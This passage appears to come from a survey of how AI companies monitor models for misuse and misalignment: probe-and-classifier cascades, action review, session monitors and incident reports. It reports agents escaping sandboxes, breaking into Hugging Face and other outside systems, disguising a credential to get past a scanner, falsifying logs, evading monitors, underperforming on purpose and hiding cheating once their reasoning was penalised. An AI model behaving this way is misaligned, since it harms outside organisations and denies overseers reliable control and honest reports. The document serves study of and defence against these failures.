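The exchange classifier also took longer to break. Four attacks on the previous version got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

### How a first stage can afford false alarms

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse.

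If the smaller classifier could refuse requests itself, flagging 10% of traffic would make Claude almost unusable. In the cascade, its false alarms only trigger a second check by the larger classifier, which users don't notice unless that classifier also raises an alarm. The researchers could therefore set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one. If running the larger classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.10 for the second, or 0.43 in total. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so reducing the compute it uses could save much more than passing fewer cases to the second stage.

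The complete two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Only part of this reduction came from the two-stage design, because the researchers had also updated the models and made the software more efficient. The new second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, which leaves a factor of roughly two for the two-stage design.

### Replacing the first classifier with a probe

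A linear probe is a good candidate for the first stage because it reuses activations that Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The difficulty, as with the probes described earlier, is learning to score individual tokens from labels that cover whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless questions about chemistry, and only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening, because half the examples with that opening are labelled "harmful".

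The researchers avoided this by giving each token a weight that grows exponentially with its score. With their settings, a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even if the conversation later becomes harmful. In a harmless conversation, a single high score gets a large weight and therefore a heavy penalty. This suits how the probe is used, since one high score can be enough to interrupt the reply.

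During training, the researchers also averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens to reduce the effect of stray spikes. The live system uses the moving average described earlier because this method requires storing only one number between tokens.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not used in training. It worked better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The researchers had set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of a public collection of general chatbot conversations, which probably contains few detailed questions from biologists or chemists. The false alarm rate can therefore be low on average but much higher for the people with the best reasons to ask about such subjects.

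Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. This is good evidence that a probe can improve a text monitor that a company already uses, as well as save computation. The researchers chose the combination's weights using the test data, which would normally inflate its results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

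In the final system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to the larger text classifier. The system then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

So the probe can't refuse a request by itself, but it still influences the decision after the text classifier has given its verdict.

Anthropic ran this system on live traffic during December 2025 without letting it refuse any requests. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05%. It used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the cascade of two text classifiers.

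Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system in 2025. By their own figures, the final system compares less well with a newer one, the cascade of two text classifiers, which refused 0.036% of requests. If the traffic was similar, adding the probe increased refusals by about 140 per million requests. That increase may be acceptable given such a large saving, but the final system isn't better in every respect. The refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as false alarms, so we can't tell from it how many of those 500 people had asked for something harmful.

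Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of them found a universal jailbreak. The paid attackers who had tested the cascade of two text classifiers didn't find one either, but experts outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. How reassuring a failed search is therefore depends on the skill of the searchers.

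### Google's probes for long requests

Google's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations while it processes the user's input, but not while it generates its reply. False alarms are especially likely in this domain because a harmful request can look like defensive security work, which in turn resembles ordinary programming.

Probes that Google trained on short requests missed most attacks hidden in very long ones. In a long request, ordinary tokens take up most of an attention probe's weight and dilute the signal from the attack. Training on short requests taught the probe which tokens matter, but not how much weight they need in a long request.

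*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* proposes two remedies. The first, MultiMax, is the hard maximum described earlier. It avoids the dilution, but a longer request gives ordinary tokens more chances to produce a stray high score.

The second remedy, which Google selected as its main probe, keeps the learned weights but applies them only within a window of ten tokens. For the window that ends at token t, it computes

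v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ,

where vⱼ is a token's score, αⱼ is its weight, and both sums cover only those ten tokens. The probe then uses the highest window average in the request. Text outside the window no longer appears in the denominator, so a harmful passage gets the same score in a short request and a long one.

Google could instead have trained its probes on long requests, but that takes much more compute, as noted earlier, and trying many designs would take even more. Google trained probes from many random starting points, and those that did best on validation data also tended to do well on the test data. It also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, to search for new designs. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve found a design that beat the standard ones.

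Google also chose the new probes' thresholds using only short attacks and ordinary short requests, so the selected probe's low miss rate on long attacks didn't come from fitting the threshold to long requests. But better pooling can't correct every difference between training and use. Google concludes that probes also need varied training data, and that its methods didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

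Google's cascade sends a request to a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when the request's probe score is middling. The cascade made fewer errors and missed fewer attacks than Flash alone, while using Flash on about 8% of requests.

Google's probe can flag the highest-scoring requests without a second check, which saves a call when the case is clear, while Anthropic's system always runs the text classifier before refusing. Google's approach would risk false alarms if some harmless requests scored very high, as security researchers' requests might. Anthropic's system uses a little more computation to avoid that problem. Neither system checks low-scoring requests further.

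A monitor that reads only the request also misses evidence in the reply. Anthropic found that reconstruction attacks often became easier to detect once the model began to answer, because the reply put the fragments together. But a monitor that reads requests can act before the model writes anything harmful.

### OpenAI's review of actions before they run

A coding agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words. OpenAI's agent Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a specified folder and run local commands. Anything else, including many ordinary network calls, needs the user's approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users found these interruptions so frustrating that some switched to a mode with no restrictions, which made their sessions less safe.

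Auto-review sends Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox to a separate agent instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

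This system uses a fixed rule to select actions for review, whereas the other two companies' cascades use a probe. The rule needs no training and no threshold, but it depends only on where an action takes effect. In the coding session from the first section, the upload at action 14 contacts an outside website, so it would normally go to the reviewer before it ran, though the reviewer would need the earlier context to recognise it as harmful. Action 11, which copies the customer records into a local file, might not go to the reviewer. Harmful actions inside the sandbox, such as deleting useful work in the folder that Codex may edit, wouldn't be reviewed.

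False alarms do less damage in Codex than in a chatbot because the agent can often find another route. Working around a denied action takes Codex some time and computation, while a chatbot that refuses a question about chemistry leaves the user without an answer. A monitor of actions can therefore reasonably be stricter than one that ends a conversation.

The approvals are harder to assess because the sample doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have denied. If there were seven, the reviewer would have caught only half of the bad actions while approving 99% of requests. OpenAI does report that Auto-review did well in tests with dangerous actions and catches many of the actions people would want stopped. The company trusts the system enough to run most of its internal Codex desktop app use, measured in tokens, in this mode.

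The three two-stage systems pass on similar shares of traffic, even though they judge different things:

| | Anthropic's final classifier system | Google's probe cascade | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | A request and its reply | A request | An action |
| First stage | Linear probe | Probe with ten-token windows | Sandbox rules |
| Share passed on | About 5.5% | About 8% | 7.2% in the sample |
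| Second stage | Text classifier | Text monitor | Separate agent |
| Who decides after that | Both stages, by weighted score | The text monitor | The separate agent |

### OpenAI's investigation of whole sessions

OpenAI also monitors its internal agents for misalignment, which shows up as behaviour that its staff didn't ask for or allow. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an earlier version of this system. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' tool calls and internal reasoning after each session ended. It looked for conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

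Such a monitor can connect action 14 with everything before it, but only after the upload. It complements Auto-review, which can act in time but evaluates only one action.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company later introduced universal monitoring of full trajectories, including chains of thought, for its Astra model and expanded its monitoring of training and evaluation runs in which models use tools. Monitoring these runs matters because a model can cause harm with its tools before the company releases it, even internally.

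By October 2026, OpenAI had organised its internal monitoring into the cascade outlined in the first section, with four automated layers before a case reaches a person. The cascade is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates, whereas the earlier system reviewed finished sessions.

The order of the layers suits long agent sessions. When the activation probes raise an alarm, a reviewing model can read the text and recognise many false alarms. An investigating agent can in principle also look for evidence outside the passage that triggered the alarm. In the coding session, it could open fixture.tar.gz, find the customer records and check whether the upload succeeded. A person would then receive an account of what happened instead of a score.

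Suppose each of the four automated layers passes on 5% of the harmless sessions it receives, and their errors are independent. Of a million harmless sessions, 50,000 would reach the reviewing model, 2,500 the investigating agent, 125 the further automated investigation, and about six a person, which is few enough to investigate thoroughly. In practice, more would probably reach a person, because several layers may wrongly flag an unusual but harmless session for the same reason.

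Recall also multiplies across layers. If each of four layers keeps 95% of the harmful sessions it receives, only about 81% of them reach a person. Every layer therefore needs high recall, and early layers should pass on anything doubtful. The investigating agent has to be especially careful not to dismiss real cases, because it may accept a plausible innocent explanation written by the monitored agent.

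OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to evade the monitors. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they are few and include only failures that somebody has already discovered. The company can generate as many simulated attacks as it likes, but they may not resemble the failures of a real agent. An audit can reveal failures that nobody anticipated, provided it includes sessions the monitors did not flag.

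OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) gives monitoring a second purpose, which is to measure how well aligned a model is. The company uses what it observes during training and internal use for this, alongside fixed tests and audits that deliberately provoke bad behaviour. The monitor's error rates must be known, because otherwise a fall in alarms could come from either a better model or a weaker monitor.

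### Measuring how much agent activity is overseen

AI companies seldom disclose how much of their agents' work they monitor. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing this information, along with the share of AI research done by AI and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own position on each. The oversight measure concerns Anthropic's ability to oversee what agents do on its systems and to intervene.

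The second half of that definition is important because a company could truthfully announce that it monitors 95% of its agents' actions and still give a very misleading impression of its ability to prevent harm. Suppose it reviews 40% of all actions before they run and 55% afterwards, and its monitor catches 70% of the harmful actions it reviews. If harmful actions are spread evenly, the company could block 28% of them, would discover another 38.5% afterwards, and would miss the rest.

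Measuring coverage as a percentage of actions also gives reading a log file the same weight as changing a production database. An agent may take thousands of harmless actions for every risky one, so a company could reach high coverage while leaving its most sensitive systems unmonitored. Separate figures for actions that are hard to undo would be more informative than one total.

Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and track measures like these. This could make the figures much more credible, especially if the evaluators can choose which sessions to examine. If a company chose the sessions itself, it could pass the inspection with a monitor that works only on familiar cases.

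### Why misuse and misalignment need different monitors

Anthropic's classifiers and Google's probes are designed to detect people who want something harmful, while OpenAI's internal system is designed to detect agents that do something their users didn't want. A monitor that works well for one of these problems can be nearly useless for the other.

The engineer in the coding session asks for an ordinary repair, so a probe that reads the request would have nothing to flag, and a classifier for weapons content would not flag the upload either. Conversely, if a user asks for help with an attack and the agent provides it, the agent's behaviour matches the user's intent, so a monitor that looks only for departures from that intent would not flag the session. OpenAI therefore plans for both misuse by users and misbehaviour by models when outside customers use its models, while its internal monitoring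 concentrates on the models' own behaviour.

Misuse and misalignment monitors also need different tests. Anthropic can pay people to attempt misuse and count their successes, but no one can produce spontaneous misalignment on request. An agent instructed to act badly provides only a simulated case, and its reasoning may mention the instruction, making detection easier. Developers therefore have far fewer realistic harmful examples for testing misalignment monitors, and their estimates of recall are usually less reliable.

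Users can adapt to refusals, and models can adapt to a monitor if the company uses its verdicts in training. That training could teach the models to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI tries to avoid creating this incentive when designing its monitoring system.

### Counting what the monitors miss

A company can easily count its monitors' alarms because each one leaves a record, but to count misses it has to search the traffic that the monitors passed, where misses are very rare.

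Suppose one million sessions have passed through a monitor without an alarm, and 100 of them were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of including one of the 100. The company would need to check about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful session. At ten minutes each, that would take people 5,000 hours, so another model would have to do most of the checking, and it might miss the same harmful sessions that the monitor missed.

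A smaller sample can give a useful, though not very reassuring, upper limit on missed harm. If reviewers correctly assess 3,000 randomly chosen passed sessions and find no harm, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all passed sessions were harmful. That still allows nearly 1,000 misses in a million passed sessions.

Sampling more heavily just below the alarm threshold usually finds more misses for the same effort. But the company also has to sample the lowest scores, because the first monitor may score an unfamiliar attack as completely harmless.

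Planted attacks avoid the problem that real attacks are rare, since the company knows how many it inserted and can follow them through every stage. But they measure recall only for the kinds of attack someone thought to plant. Anthropic's rate of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts has a similar limit, and it also depends on how people search. An attacker who submits many small variations of a failed method lowers the rate without testing the system much further.

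Companies also have an understandable reason to withhold some of this information. If a company published which sessions it doesn't monitor or which attacks its probes miss, attackers could immediately exploit these gaps. Independent evaluators could instead examine the full results and publish only the overall recall, how they measured it and how uncertain it is.

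## Incident reports: which signal caught the failure or could have

A serious incident can reveal a failure that monitoring missed and that random sampling would probably never have found. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of agents that broke rules during the companies' own tests and internal work. In the most damaging case, no monitor was reading the reasoning of the agents involved, so a finer monitor on the workloads OpenAI already covered would have made no difference.

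### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access but could install software through an internal package server. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They used the package server to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

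OpenAI did have monitoring, but it covered networks, accounts and servers. OpenAI's technical report describes four occasions on which people or monitors noticed something:

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a search for open network ports | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
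| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package server failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual use of the server's credentials | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The last alert came just over eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. In the hours between the alert and the shutdown, agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems.

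These coarse signals helped the responders identify the right test on 27 June and discover that its agents were using the package server as a message board. They may have let the run continue because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so they expected to see signs of an attack.

The agents' written reasoning was much less ambiguous. One agent, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A responder who read that line wouldn't have had to guess whether the activity belonged to the test. But OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had concentrated on internal coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools.

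### Would an alarm have come in time?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible because the agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they extracted anything from Hugging Face, and they discussed their plans openly.

However, the claim comes from the company whose monitoring failed, and it concerns a system the company expanded after learning what to look for. OpenAI doesn't describe the test behind the claim or give the system's false alarm rate. It does say it used hindsight to improve the recall of the monitors it used in its retrospective reviews. The current system also starts with the activation probes described earlier, so even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that reading the chain of thought alone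 would have been enough.

A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If staff had followed that rule on 19 July, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts contained plenty of evidence for a monitor to find. But the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it neither confirms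 nor contradicts the claim about early warning.

The investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. A language model that monitors long sessions could easily have the same weakness.

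About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, and these falsifications were all small tests of the technique. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Neither report explains the difference. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so the chain of thought was probably a more reliable record than the actions. This might change if agents came to expect a grader to read their chain of thought.

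The Cloud Security Alliance argues that a package install, a credential lookup and an outbound request each look ordinary, and that only the sequence reveals the breach. That may be true of those steps, but the port search and many lines of the agents' reasoning were each suspicious enough on their own to raise an alert. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that neither report mentions activations, and argues for probes because they don't depend on what the agents wrote. He acknowledges that his probes detect concepts, not intentions. Since these agents described their attack in plain words, extending text monitoring to this workload would have been a simpler improvement.

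OpenAI's data also suggest that long attempts at unsolved tasks would have been a good place to start for a company that couldn't monitor every run closely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

### A sequence of acceptable steps

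OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure in a deployment the company was monitoring. An internal model could work on one problem for very long periods, but the controls on it mostly checked actions one at a time.

In one session, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI concludes that a series of steps can lead to something nobody would approve, even if each step looks acceptable.

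The case supports judging longer stretches of a trace, and equally supports reading the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI, the model stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A monitor that read only this step and its reasoning could have caught it. The rest of the trace would have mattered more if the model had not stated its purpose.

In another session, the model was told to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it. As with the upload at action 14 in the coding session, reviewing the session only after it finished would have been too late.

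OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole trace as it grows, much like the whole-history monitors described earlier. The monitor can pause the session until the user checks it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

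One of those misses was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so the low rating partly reflects luck. The replays are also imperfect because the model doesn't always try to repeat the same action. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of cases or a false alarm rate, although it describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and has been working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

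### Break-ins that Anthropic found afterwards

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching old transcripts.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set in August, about seven months after it happened. Examining the 141,000 transcripts more finely wouldn't have caught it, because the incident wasn't in them. A later search started with 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged, and the search found nothing else as serious.

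Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The classifiers that block hacking requests to its public models would have stopped all three, but Anthropic doesn't use them during hacking tests because they would also stop most legitimate ones. Two other monitors gave more useful results: auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, and the offline monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, which reads transcripts afterwards.

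| | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that auto mode would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions flagged by the offline monitor, with reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Some, because the model wrote about the harm |
| Actions flagged by the offline monitor, without reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | None |

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated, which led the offline monitor to treat the actions as permitted. By contrast, the internal research model's actions looked like an ordinary hacking test, and only the comments in its reasoning revealed the harm.

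Giving a monitor the chain of thought can therefore hide a problem as well as reveal one. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when either version raises an alarm. This would roughly double the number of calls and produce more false alarms.

The alarm unit matters here too. If the 1% applies to all 1,881 of Mythos 5's actions, the monitor flagged about 19. That might be enough if a single flag sent the session to a reviewer. But this monitor passes its flags through a second filter, and Anthropic expects the monitor would have missed the incident.

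Another experiment suggests that a monitor can sometimes do better with less context. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. A monitor that reads tool results without the agent's commentary might therefore detect sooner that an agent has reached the real internet. Anthropic doesn't report how often the copies would mistake simulated results for real ones, so the monitor's false alarm rate is unknown.

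### What internal readouts added

Anthropic also examined activations to find out whether Mythos 5 believed its own claim that the internet was simulated. It used the natural language autoencoder described earlier and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word.

Mythos 5 referred to a simulated environment in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. The lens detected signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in matched text.

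Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts. The descriptions can contain invented statements, and there is no comparison figure for the 19%. The descriptions might also reflect the realistic tool results the model had just read, whatever it concluded from them. In 4% of Mythos 5's answers to later questions, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising. But the model was then writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only have summarised that text.

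Most of the explanation came from the transcripts and from experiments that edited them. When the researchers added signs that the network was real, Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility more often but didn't clearly change its actions. An unambiguous statement that a host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Opus 4.7, which had written outright that its target was real, acted against that target in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%. The readouts gave a clue about whether Mythos 5's stated belief was sincere, but they didn't settle the question or help find the incidents.

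### What a single case can establish

A transcript records what a model did once, which may not be what it usually does. The internal research model ended its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic has also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had called the internet simulated. By September it considered that reasoning biased, and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

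Case reports can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because they leave out ordinary sessions and undiscovered failures. Replaying an incident tests whether a monitor catches that incident, but doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms during normal work. Companies also choose which replays to publish. Anthropic's admission that its offline monitor would have missed Mythos 5 is more convincing than OpenAI's claim of an early warning, because the admission reflects badly on Anthropic.

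Outside investigators could check such claims if they had enough access. The Decoder reports that METR wants to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other developers can check whether their monitors would have raised an alarm, and at which action.

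## Measurements of whether the signals stay readable in newer models

If a company relies on written reasoning because the agents in the Hugging Face breach wrote openly about their attack, it is assuming that later models will write as openly.

In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, the company wrote in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its new model was harder to monitor than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar trend in the institute's tests of unreleased models. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor and colleagues found that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

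### Solving problems without writing anything

One of AISI's measures is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working, with difficulty expressed as the time a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

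A monitor can't read a plan if the model can form it without writing it down. In the coding session from the first section, the agent used 40 tokens to decide that the data rule probably didn't apply. A person could make that decision in well under a minute, so a model with Astra's ability might make it without writing anything down.

An outside test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used 37 sets of tasks, including science questions, puzzles and programming, to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

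The estimate is very uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. One reader questioned this assumption, and with three imaginary sets instead of ten, the estimate is roughly 40 minutes. Astra's horizon for succeeding 80% of the time was only about a minute and a half, so it can't work reliably for long without written reasoning.

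Readers disagreed about what this means for monitoring. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate it, and that a model could repeat this throughout a long task. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too short to plan an escape past good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning. They disagreed partly about whether a model can connect many short unwritten thoughts into one plan, which neither test measures.

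The outside test also found that more text doesn't necessarily make reasoning more readable. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition maths problem, Astra's accuracy rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers were unrelated to the problems, but they gave the model more tokens over which to compute.

### Control over what the reasoning shows

A model might also write out its reasoning but leave out the part a monitor needs. Researchers measure this ability, called controllability, by telling a model to omit certain content from its reasoning and checking whether it does. In AISI's tests, recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble doing it consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models had explicit instructions, so the tests don't measure how often they would omit something on their own.

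The trend isn't steady across companies. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that on one test, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet. An older model isn't necessarily easier to monitor, and a lack of reported problems doesn't show that a model is easy to monitor.

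AISI also tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox without triggering an alarm from a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it doesn't name, succeeded in 32% of its attempts.

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. Still, the monitor never relied on written reasoning, so the problem isn't limited to that signal. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

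OpenAI tested Astra by telling it to evade monitoring. The model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the company thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards Astra as better aligned, and its other tests support this. But Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which could account for some of the difference. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to count bad actions without relying on what the model writes about them.

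Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored. Measurements taken under those conditions may not match the same monitor's results in ordinary use.

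### What in training changes these abilities

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies which parts of training affect the two abilities. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, mainly affects how well the model reasons without writing. The usual measure of success in pretraining is perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity solved problems better without written reasoning, and some architectural changes also improved this ability.

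Later training can increase controllability, whether through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, or through training on text written by other models.

The effect of perplexity is probably harder to avoid, since developers want models that predict text better. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without written reasoning. The post also cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times so that it can do more computation before writing each token.

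OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. They measure what a model can do, but a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. Controllability tests also tell the model what to hide, while a misbehaving model would have to work out for itself what a monitor might object to. But developers can measure the proxies on ordinary problems, without waiting for a model to misbehave.

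### When training penalises the reasoning

A Google training run shows how quickly a readable signal can lose its value. In a small run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, compares the start and end of training:

- The model used words related to cheating 61% less often.
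- Signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of cheating fairly reflect how much cheating occurred, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. Cases the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the model's words would have seen cheating fall by about 10% when it had risen by 26%.

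In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty, the amount of talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from comparing only two runs.

The mechanism doesn't require the model to intend any deception. Suppose a coding task gives 1 point for passing the tests, and the model can pass them honestly only 30% of the time. Cheating always passes. If a monitor that reads the reasoning takes off 0.5 points whenever the model mentions the cheating, the average rewards are:

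| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 |

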